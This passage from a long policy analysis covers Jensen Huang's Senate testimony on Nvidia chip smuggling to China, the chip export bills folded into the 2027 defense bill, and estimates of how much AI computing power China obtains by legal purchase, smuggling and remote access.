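Huang abandoned that claim when Scott questioned him. He told the committee he believed that "computers are being smuggled" with Nvidia's chips inside them. This was the first time he had acknowledged that people had smuggled Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

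Prosecutors learned little from the admission, since they had already charged people with smuggling such chips. It mattered more for Nvidia's public position, because the company can no longer treat diversion as a rumor. It could also affect the company's legal position in later sales. Knowing that smuggling happens is not the same as knowing that a particular buyer is a smuggler, but a seller that accepts the general problem will find it harder to explain why it ignored warning signs about a customer.

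Huang continued to deny that Nvidia had knowingly broken export law. In his written statement, he said he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", which leaves open whether it was. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Grilled By Senators From Both Parties* (Bourg, 2026), written from the hearing room, reported that Huang changed parts of his earlier statements. Senators treated the changes as a reason to doubt him, although witnesses often correct themselves after a long interview.

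Other senators concentrated on his judgment:

- **Jim Banks** of Indiana accused Huang of dismissing national security warnings. The headline of his interview that evening, PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026), puts the charge more strongly than the testimony supports. Huang admitted that smuggling takes place, but not that he knew of it when Nvidia made the sales.
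- **Katie Britt** of Alabama suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety.
- **Pete Ricketts** of Nebraska questioned his credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members.
- **Andy Kim** of New Jersey, the only Democrat of the four, asked how well Nvidia knew the people who rent its chips from cloud companies.

Britt was responding to a defense that Huang also made in his statement. Huang wrote that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". That may be true of the risk that a foreign intelligence service would target him personally. It is much less convincing for export policy, since he had publicly warned about the chip dispute with China since 2023 and had lobbied the president on it.

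His written statement also avoided arguing over the bills. He set out three principles: the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, the United States should get the best chips first and get more of them than any other country, and open models are important to innovation. The first principle supports selling abroad, but he did not ask senators to keep the Chinese market open. He wrote that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply.

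Huang also disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of office, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials give Nvidia's board assurances about his return. The offer, made while the White House was also lobbying for his return, helps explain the government input that the board cited when it reinstated him.

### Nvidia's new compliance posts

Huang told senators that Nvidia already had a global team working on export controls within strong legal and finance departments. The company made several additions in November and December:

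- a **chief compliance officer**, who will report to a committee of the board
- a **vice president of global intelligence**
- a **National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee** of the board
- a direct reporting line from the **chief security officer** to Huang

Huang also promised stronger physical security and cybersecurity, with new training for staff.

The compliance officer's reporting line is the most useful of these changes because it lets someone inside Nvidia raise concerns about a sale, or about the chief executive, without going through him. How well it works will depend on whom Nvidia hires. The intelligence post could help with a problem like Megaspeed, where the warning signs were in ownership records and Megaspeed's sudden growth rather than in anything the customer said.

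The decision to have the chief security officer report to Huang is harder to judge. It should give security more weight in the company's decisions. But a security chief also has to watch for foreign intelligence services that target executives, and one allegedly targeted Huang. The officer would now have to raise a concern about Huang's contacts with Huang himself, unless the board provides another route.

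Nvidia had said that Megaspeed passed its review without any red flags. New positions will not prevent a repeat unless the company also changes what its reviewers count as a red flag and when they may stop a sale. Huang gave no details on either in his statement.

### The conditional subpoena for Lutnick

Faisal reported that Lutnick was first due to testify in public on December 10. He backed out on December 1, and Scott indicated that he might subpoena him, according to ABC News' *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance* (2026). The next day the committee set a sworn, transcribed interview for December 17, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Lutnick looks forward to 'clearing the air' on Nvidia on 17 December*. That evening Lutnick agreed to a public hearing, also on December 17, and wrote on X that he had "nothing to hide."

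Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, did not want to rely on that promise. At the end of Huang's hearing, he asked the committee to authorize a subpoena in case Lutnick failed to appear. *Lutnick Must Answer for Nvidia* (Shalev, 2026) quotes Tillis as saying, "He reneged and then re-upped." The committee approved the motion by voice vote, and no senator objected aloud. Scott can now issue the subpoena without another vote, but only if Lutnick does not appear on December 17.

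Enforcing a subpoena against a cabinet secretary is difficult. The Senate could hold him in contempt and refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department would decide whether to bring charges, and it usually declines when the president supports the official. A lawsuit could take months. The vote was therefore mostly a political rebuke, in which a Republican committee publicly refused to take a Republican cabinet member at his word. Trump called it "somewhat insulting" on December 4 but added, "Let them issue the subpoena."

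After the vote, Tom Cotton, the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told CBS on December 6 that something had gone "badly wrong" inside Commerce. Mollman (2026) reports in *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* that other lawmakers have suggested taking export controls away from Lutnick, withholding money from his department or removing him. A White House official told Mollman that Trump "maintains complete confidence" in him.

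### What the testimony settled

Huang's testimony ended the argument over whether people smuggle Nvidia's chips into China. It also established that he had been in direct contact with Trump while the board was deciding whether to take him back. He testified to Congress that nobody gave him a defensive briefing, and no official has publicly contradicted this.

The number of smuggled chips remains unknown. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) lists it among the questions senators pressed. Without a number, Congress cannot tell whether smuggling adds much to the computing power China gets from licensed sales and remote access. Huang also did not establish whether any of the chips came from Megaspeed. The company's own census or the Justice Department's investigation is more likely to resolve that than another hearing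 with him.

Huang could not answer other questions because they concern decisions inside the government. Senators still need to learn why Commerce took so long to list Megaspeed, who told investigators to get Kessler's approval before contacting Nvidia, and whether the company's lawyers affected the case. Shalev also reports that Nvidia's lawyer marked up Commerce's draft rules. Agencies often ask companies for technical comments, so senators would need to see what he changed and whether other companies had the same opportunity.

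It is also unclear when Trump learned about Huang's relationship with the Megaspeed executive. Public Trust Tracker records one account from unnamed sources that officials briefed him in October 2025, and another that Rubio told him in May 2026, during a refueling stop in Alaska on the way to China. Asked on November 9 whether he had known at the time of that trip, Trump said, "No, I didn't hear about it then." The memo and briefing records on Warren and Coons's list could resolve this. Democrats have also promised more hearings once they control both chambers.

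## How the bills reached the annual defense bill

Congress tried to put a chip export measure into the defense bill in 2025 but dropped it before the final vote. Lawmakers tried again a year later with the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. By December 3, 2026, the leaders of both chambers and of the committees involved had agreed to include all three.

### The GAIN AI Act in 2025

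Jim Banks led the earlier measure, the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act. It would have required chipmakers to give American companies priority before exporting chips to China and other "countries of concern", according to a report from The Hill that the blog Spiegelstuff (2025) reposted. The act would not have banned any sale, but Chinese buyers could have waited a long time for chips when American developers were competing for every available one.

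The Senate passed the act as part of its defense bill in October 2025. The vote was 77 to 20, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Negotiators dropped the act from the final version after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to Lawfare. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026) says Nvidia led the campaign with White House support. Huang visited the Capitol in late 2025 and told reporters the measure would hurt the United States.

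The House Armed Services Committee published the final text, more than 3,000 pages long, on the night of Sunday, December 7, 2025 (MeriTalk). Trump announced the next day that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. If the act had survived, Nvidia would have had to serve American buyers before its new Chinese customers. The administration's H200 rule, issued about five weeks later, included a milder version of this requirement, a certification of American supply.

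The best-known figure for Nvidia's lobbying comes from Banks. He told Huang at the Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that the company had "spent $5 million dollars" and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, Faisal reported. Banks did not give a source. Federal disclosure forms could not confirm that Nvidia spent that much on his bill alone, because companies report their total lobbying expenses each quarter and list the bills they lobbied on, but do not divide the money among them. If the $5 million comes from those forms, it covers everything Nvidia lobbied on. Nvidia would take in the same amount by selling 200 H200s at $25,000 each.

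Banks raised the subject because Huang had just testified that American companies should get the most advanced chips first, which is roughly what the GAIN AI Act would have required. Huang said he did not remember calling the bill harmful and did not know its details. He could have argued that a company can support the bill's goal and still object to proving in each license application that it has met that goal, but he did not.

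Negotiators also left a proposal to override state AI laws out of the 2025 bill, even though Trump supported it, MeriTalk reported. Keeping a measure out of the defense bill is much easier than getting one in, because a few objections from the right people are enough to block it.

A measure that fails one year can also return the next. The final 2025 bill restricted American investment in sensitive Chinese industries and federal contracts with Chinese biotechnology companies. Congress had left both out of similar legislation a year earlier, according to The Star's *US Congress unveils bill with curbs on China tech investment* (2025).

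### From the Senate committee to the manager's amendment

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill for fiscal year 2027, S. 4784, on June 5, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Rounds cheers committee passage of 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Twelve days later, FDD Action (2026) announced a coalition letter that asked Congress to add the AI OVERWATCH Act and limits on remote access, among other measures, to the annual defense bill. Alexandria Paolozzi Moore, who handles FDD Action's government relations, said China was trying to close the AI gap through smuggling, remote access, its own chip production and "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

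Banks announced on July 14 that the AI OVERWATCH Act would be in the Senate's defense bill. The next day, the newsletter item *Tech* reported that the manager's amendment would include all three bills but that much about the defense bill was "still in flux." Roll Call reported that Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had agreed to include Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act.

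A manager's amendment has no effect until the Senate adopts it, and the Senate did not adopt this one. Democrats blocked the defense bill that same week because they objected to Trump's war in Iran, and it had still not passed the Senate in September. On October 15, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version because the full Senate had not passed one. The three bills therefore reached the final negotiations in 2026 without a Senate vote. The GAIN AI Act had won a Senate vote as part of the 2025 bill and still failed.

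### What the House passed

The House passed its own defense bill, H.R. 8800, on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The vote was almost entirely along party lines. Adam Smith of Washington, the top Democrat on House Armed Services, said that a vote for anything in defense was in effect a vote for the war.

House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a bill with stricter voter identification rules, to the defense bill before sending it to the Senate. Trump had said he would not sign other legislation until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act. Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes for it.

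The sponsors of the three chip bills had offered them as amendments in June to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments members can vote on. The House appears not to have adopted them. Three conservative groups later wrote to House leaders asking them to include the bills in the final text, and one of the groups, American Compass, cited only the Senate manager's amendment as already containing them. The groups would probably have mentioned a House vote in favor of the bills.

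H.R. 8800 did contain other technology measures. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) supports sections that would extend a cybersecurity law through 2035 and set up a trial of data centers in orbit. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the House and Senate committee versions also dealt with autonomous weapons, military purchases of AI and adversaries' AI capabilities.

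The table compares what House sponsors proposed, what Senate leaders accepted, and the version negotiators had reached by early December.

| Subject | House amendments offered in June | Senate manager's amendment, July | Negotiated version, as Faisal reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips for China | No licenses, no end date | No licenses for 18 months | No licenses for at least 18 months |
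| Other advanced chips | Congress can block a license by joint resolution | Commerce certifies that conditions are met | Congress has 30 days to block a license |
| Location of exported chips | Audits, attestations or signals from the chip | Tracking on the chip, with reports of diversion or tampering | Location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| Chipmaking machines | Talks with allies, then US controls | Talks with allies, then US controls | 150 days for allies to align; US permission for servicing |
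| Remote access | No ban | Part of Commerce's certification | Covers overseas data centers |

The negotiators seem to have taken the 18 months from the Senate, and the power to block licenses and the choice of location checks from the House. People familiar with the talks told reporters that the bills had changed only slightly, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. That is a fair description of the changes since the June and July versions, but several of the original bills were much stricter.

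### The lobbying of September 2026

On September 3, industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council wrote to congressional leaders asking them to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill. The council's members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google. In the letter, quoted by Roll Call, the groups argued that "merely creating the impression" of deeper government control over American technology would do harm by making foreign buyers distrust it. They also objected that the MATCH Act would damage diplomacy with allies. Roll Call, citing Axios, reported that the AI developer Anthropic was an exception to the industry's campaign.

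Nvidia and AMD also stepped up their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials, according to a September 29 Politico report cited in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The companies wanted the administration to persuade lawmakers to remove or soften the provisions, as it had with the GAIN AI Act. They had good access to the White House. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had attended the state dinner for Xi Jinping a week before the report, and on the day it came out Huang was due at the White House for a meeting on AI with Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson.

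The two companies repeated the argument that restrictions would speed up China's own chipmaking. Mills cites figures from the research firm Bernstein that weaken this argument. Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market to fall from about 40 percent in 2025 to about 8 percent by the end of 2026, with Huawei reaching about half. Most of that fall came in a year when Washington was approving H200 sales and Beijing was discouraging them, so China was already replacing Nvidia without the bills. The figures also suggest that the bills would stop fewer sales than their supporters hope, at least while Beijing keeps discouraging them.

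Three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, wrote to Johnson and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, that the bills were "urgently needed". Semafor, which first reported the letter, said the White House opposed the bills. Part of Johnson's own movement thus disagreed with Trump and Nvidia about them. In November, after the scandal broke, Johnson said there was a growing consensus in Congress for limiting chip exports to China.

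### How negotiators write the final text

In the traditional procedure, each chamber passes its own defense bill and appoints members to a conference committee, which works out a single version. In recent years the leaders of the Armed Services committees have usually done this informally instead. In 2026 those leaders are Wicker and Jack Reed in the Senate, and Mike Rogers of Alabama and Adam Smith in the House. The process works roughly as follows:

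1. The four leaders and their staff settle the military provisions and collect the measures that belong to other committees.
2. They ask the leaders of those committees whether they accept the measures. For export controls, this means House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking.
3. The leaders of the House and Senate decide the disputes that remain.
4. The committees publish the text, and each chamber votes on the whole of it, normally with no chance to amend it.

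The second step depends on custom. Armed Services leaders could include a measure over another chair's objection, but they seldom do, because they need that chair's cooperation on other matters and would not want another committee to do the same to them. So one chair can often keep a measure out without a vote or public explanation.

Once a measure is in the published text of the defense bill, opponents can stop it only by defeating the entire bill. So lobbying is most useful in the weeks before publication, when few people outside the negotiations can see what is changing.

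### Tim Scott's approval

Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed. He gave it on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), reported that he had not previously signaled support for the bills.

Scott was the committee leader who could have quietly refused. The others were easier to win over because Brian Mast had written the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, Gregory Meeks had cosponsored it, and Elizabeth Warren supported all three bills.

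Scott did not object in principle to using the defense bill for this kind of policy. In December 2025 he promoted his committee's China measures in that year's bill, including new steps for reviewing foreign purchases of property near sensitive sites, and linked them to the debate over chips and AI (Fox Business' *Scott pushes 'aggressive posture against China,' focusing on chips, AI*).

He has not explained why he approved the bills when he did. The scandal is an obvious reason, since it would have been awkward to question Huang on television about smuggling while delaying a bill against it. Refusing would also have gained him little, because Warren is in line to take over his committee in January and could then write a stricter bill without him.

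### The case for a defense bill without chip measures

Two weeks before Scott's decision, Tiahrt called for a "clean" defense bill, one without the chip provisions. The best argument for this is procedural. Members have to vote on thousands of pages at once and cannot remove a provision they dislike, so a major change in trade policy can become law with little debate. The negotiated text also differs from anything a committee has voted on, and negotiators had not released it by December 4. A mistake in a definition or a threshold could go unnoticed until it affects companies. Disputes over unrelated measures can also delay a bill the military depends on, as the dispute over the SAVE America Act threatened to do.

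Supporters can answer that the House Foreign Affairs Committee debated and approved each of the three bills in public, by wide margins. The 2018 law that gives BIS its powers over exports also passed as part of a defense bill. LawAI calls the defense bill "one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy". It also contains many measures that have little to do with defense. For instance, the Chamber of Commerce asked negotiators to include an extension of the Export-Import Bank and a bill against organized shoplifting. A general rule against such additions would be reasonable, but Congress has never followed one, and applying such a rule only to chip measures would mostly benefit chipmakers.

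Leaving the chip provisions out of the defense bill would probably have meant no chip law in 2026, since a minority of senators could have blocked a separate bill. Tiahrt's objection that the provisions would harm the chip industry concerns their content, so it would apply equally to a separate bill.

### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

When Scott approved the measures, people involved in the talks expected the defense bill's text to be released that week. By December 4, leaders had not released it and neither chamber had voted on it. In 2025, the Senate held its final vote on December 17, ten days after the text was published.

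Trump had repeatedly said he supported keeping Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation out of China, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. But he had not endorsed the bills, and he could support a ban without wanting to give up the power to lift it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected Trump to sign the defense bill anyway. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), West said the president wanted more defense spending and money for the Iran war, so he would have to accept almost anything in the bill.

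Trump has vetoed a defense bill before. He did so in December 2020, partly because the bill did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over their users' posts. Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021, and the bill became law without the repeal.

Trump could have more room to block the bill this time because the current Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027. A president has ten days to act on a bill, not counting Sundays, and if Congress ends before then, the bill dies unless he signs it. If the defense bill reached Trump by Tuesday, December 22, the ten days would end by January 2. A day later, they would end on January 4, and he could kill the bill by not signing it. Congress would also need to finish well before December 22 to leave time to override an ordinary veto.

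Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the three measures would pass. That is a cautious estimate for a supporter. He expected a trade in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over chips. There is no public evidence of such a deal, and Huang had already been back for ten days.

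Several things could still remove some or all of the measures:

- **White House pressure.** Officials usually ask for last changes at this stage, Al-Eqtisadiah notes, and in 2025 their opposition helped defeat the GAIN AI Act.
- **Opposition to one bill.** The MATCH Act is the most exposed, and the report of Ruben Gallego's suggestion that it might have to wait came five days after Scott's approval.
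- **Failure of the defense bill.** Senate Republicans need some Democratic votes to end debate, and Democrats had already blocked the bill once over Iran. They would probably block it again if it included the SAVE America Act.

The third risk may be smaller than it was in July. Democrats want the chip measures, and Schumer sponsors one of them, so keeping them in the bill gives his party a reason to let it pass. The cybersecurity law that the House bill would extend is also due to expire in December.

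If the measures fail, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them after January 3. Warren could move a Senate bill through the Banking Committee, and Meeks is the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs. Democrats could restore parts that the negotiators weakened, such as a Blackwell ban with no end date. But a separate bill would still need some Republican votes, and Trump could veto it. The next defense bill would be an easier route, though Congress would probably not finish it until December 2027. Until then, BIS could keep approving H200 exports, and could license Blackwell chips too if Trump changed his mind.

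## Whether the scandal is an argument for tighter controls

Supporters of the three bills treat the allegations about Huang and Megaspeed as a reason to pass the bills. Others see a failure to enforce existing rules, or a private matter that is irrelevant to which chips China should be able to buy. They disagree partly about facts that researchers have tried to measure, including how many chips reach China and how badly its developers need them.

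### What people think the scandal shows

The broadest accusation is that Nvidia captured US policy. In *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Huang and the company have "for years treated America and the United States Government as adversaries". He says they lobbied both to sell China the best chips and to keep smuggling and remote access possible, and that Huang "did not need to suspect or know she was a spy" to understand the harm. This argument does not depend on the espionage allegation being true. But Mowshowitz also asserts that Huang knew the Megaspeed executive was central to diverting chips, and no public evidence establishes that.

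In *Sex, lies, and export controls*, Needham (2026) puts more of the blame on the White House. She argues that the affair was possible because Trump can decide on his own which companies make large profits. She proposes reforming how the government makes these decisions, regardless of who runs Nvidia.

People who see a failure of enforcement point out that diverting chips to China was already illegal. The advocacy group Public Citizen blames the Commerce Department in the full title of its *TIMELINE*. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over illegal sales of chip technology to China in the year to May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but more than half of that came from one toolmaker, Applied Materials, and the smuggling continued. Stricter bans are also evaded. US law forbids exports to Russia for military use, yet Ukrainian investigators found small Nvidia computers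 in a Russian cruise missile and in attack drones in 2026, Talking Points Memo reported. Chinese resellers openly offer restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers through Hong Kong warehouses, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*.

Even some supporters of tighter controls share this complaint. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said putting Megaspeed on the Entity List "has ZERO effect!" because Commerce left out the key provision, according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026).

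Trump considers the affair mostly private. On the day of Huang's return, he told CNBC that Huang had shown bad judgment in "somewhat unrelated incidents" but "did nothing wrong", according to the transcript in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Eleven days earlier he had been less sure, saying that Huang should have resigned if the woman was a spy and that he didn't know whether anyone had determined that she was (*Trump says Jensen Huang called him, said he regrets scandal’s toll*, 2026).

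A person can think the affair is irrelevant to chip policy without believing Huang is blameless. Tatlow (2026), in *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer*, argues that US controls are too soft and that "the affairs were never the point". Milton Mueller, director of the Internet Governance Project, opposes the controls. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he complains that the scandal has crowded out the question of whether they are "a wise policy".

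Some people think American companies should supply the whole world, and sell China older chips, because those sales would keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software and deny Huawei some business. Huang told senators that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, supported the H200 decision as "a return to longstanding U.S. policy". Under that policy, which officials called a sliding scale, the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned it in September 2022 in favor of keeping as large a lead as possible.

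Mueller cites a precedent from the 1990s, when the United States tried to control encryption exports as if they were weapons, then backed down. American companies now lead the markets that grew out of encryption. The comparison is loose, since anyone can copy an encryption program but very few factories can make an advanced AI chip.

### How many chips reach China, and by which route

Researchers add up different chips in "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as 1, a B200 as about 2.5 and an H20 as 0.15. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology, used this unit to estimate how much computing power China had acquired by each route.

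| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' financial filings |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 | Press investigations and indictments |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Known data centers, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
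| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

By this count, smuggled and rented chips make up about 52 percent of the total. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, similarly puts them at almost half. The table predates the first deliveries of H200s.

The smuggling figure is very uncertain because nobody can count the chips that investigators have missed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated it in two ways. The first method added up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It reduced this total for claims that might be false and chips that might not have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected cases, giving about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers on China's gray market by the volume each one might sell, giving about 700,000.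 The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The most important assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, so each chip in a known case represents roughly four smuggled chips. Epoch AI based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be much like the rate for chip smuggling. The Super Micro case (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and the Megaspeed case (about 111,000) make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. Without Megaspeed, that total would fall to about 171,000, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips reached China.

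An earlier estimate came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for its gray-market calculation. The three estimates therefore support one another less than independent estimates would.

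*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, and that public trade data alone shows about $11 billion worth in 2026. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power a million chips. That is near the top of Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled through 2025, although the SemiAnalysis figure also includes 2026.

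Gaps in trade data can have innocent causes. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it is being shipped. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, not just those with AI chips. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the machines contain AI chips because their average price is $350,000 to $450,000. The inference is reasonable, but the firm sells its more detailed data to subscribers, so outsiders cannot check the full calculation.

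Documented cases are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese university purchases over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million from 2023 to 2025. It counted only chips named in the records, so these figures are minimums. Estimates in the hundreds of thousands could still be right, but they rest largely on inference.

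Licensed sales have mattered least so far. Grunewald estimated in November that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licenses. Nvidia's latest quarterly sales to China imply a higher figure, 70,000 to 95,000, perhaps because some chips are still in Hong Kong. Licenses could still become a major route. BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips by May, which would add about 31 percent to ChinaTalk's total if Beijing let them in and Nvidia resumed shipments.

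Remote access is probably China's largest foreign source of computing power and the hardest to measure. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips suit large training runs because of the delay in reaching them from China. But that delay should matter little, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the data center. American data centers are another possible source. Even a modest share of their capacity could raise China's computing power by more than 60 percent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026).

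These estimates mostly describe conditions before the November rule on remote access. Nanos and colleagues report that, since then, data center operators with Chinese tenants have tried to sell their Nvidia chips and banks have paused loans for related projects.

### How much the shortage holds back Chinese developers

Several Chinese AI developers have said that limited access to chips holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model had gaps in its knowledge because it was trained with less computing power than the leading closed models. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American competitors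 could devote far more to research.

The prices buyers pay for smuggled chips support the complaint that chips are scarce, though scarcity is also a convenient excuse for a company that is behind. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, even without Nvidia's support. Few companies would pay that much if Chinese chips met their needs.

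Independent estimates also suggest a large gap. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are about 14 percent of the 20 million that leading chip designers had sold worldwide, by Epoch AI's count. In a companion piece for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino reached nearly the same total by working backward from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. He made his estimate without knowing the first result, but warned that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research institute BISI, cites an American lead of 21 to 49 times if China received no US chips. ChinaTalk's ratio is smaller partly because it includes the American chips that China has bought, smuggled or rented.

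Skeptics can fairly object that the controls have not stopped Chinese developers from releasing strong models, but much of this work used American chips. DeepSeek's parent, the trading firm High-Flyer, had acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, before the controls began, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have also found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such signs alone cannot show whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them lawfully abroad.

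The shortage therefore seems to limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many users they can serve more than it limits their ability to build a good model. The effect of well-enforced controls is harder to judge because nobody has yet seen the controls enforced well.

### Slower chipmakers or a protected market

Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2025, when Chinese companies supplied 41 percent (Mills, *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, 2026). In 2025, Huang cited a similar fall when he called the controls a failure (Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*, 2025). Mueller argues that Washington is creating its own competitor by forcing willing Nvidia customers to buy from Chinese suppliers.

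Market share is a poor test of this, because if the government bars one seller, the others' share rises even if they make no more chips than before. A better test is whether Chinese companies make more and better chips than they would have otherwise. Their output is still small. McGuire argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia, and dismissed Huang's remark that China was "nanoseconds behind".

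A ban on American chips increases demand for Chinese ones, while restrictions on chipmaking machines limit their supply. A company like Huawei that can already sell every chip it makes gains little at first from another customer. Over several years it could gain more, because large Chinese developers would adapt their software to its chips and report faults in them.

Beijing would probably protect the market even if Washington stopped doing so. It discouraged purchases of the H200 after Trump allowed them. Mueller mentions China's $47 billion chip investment fund of 2024, but that was the third in a series that began in 2014, eight years before the US controls. His argument is more convincing about private companies. Tencent and Alibaba had kept buying from Nvidia despite the government's ambitions, and the controls gave them their own reason to look for a Chinese supplier.

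### Whether the bills would have stopped Megaspeed

Megaspeed is accused of diverting chips to China, which it denies. It also reportedly rented chips to Chinese companies, which was generally lawful. In the table, each measure is assumed to have been in force when Megaspeed began buying chips in 2023.

| Measure | Diverting chips to China | Renting chips to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No. It limits licensed sales to Chinese buyers, and diversion was already illegal. | Not under the original bills. Possibly under the negotiated version, which covers overseas data centers. |
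| Chip Security Act | It would probably have exposed diversion sooner, without preventing the first shipments. | No. The chips would have been where they should be. |
| MATCH Act | No. It covers chipmaking machines. | No. |
| November 2026 rule, for comparison | BIS could have refused licenses for sales to Singapore and Malaysia. | Megaspeed's suppliers would have needed a license for large rentals. |

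The AI OVERWATCH Act would have applied to Megaspeed's purchases if the company had a Chinese parent, but an October 2023 rule already required a license in that case. The difficulty was finding out who owned the company, and the bill would not have made that easier.

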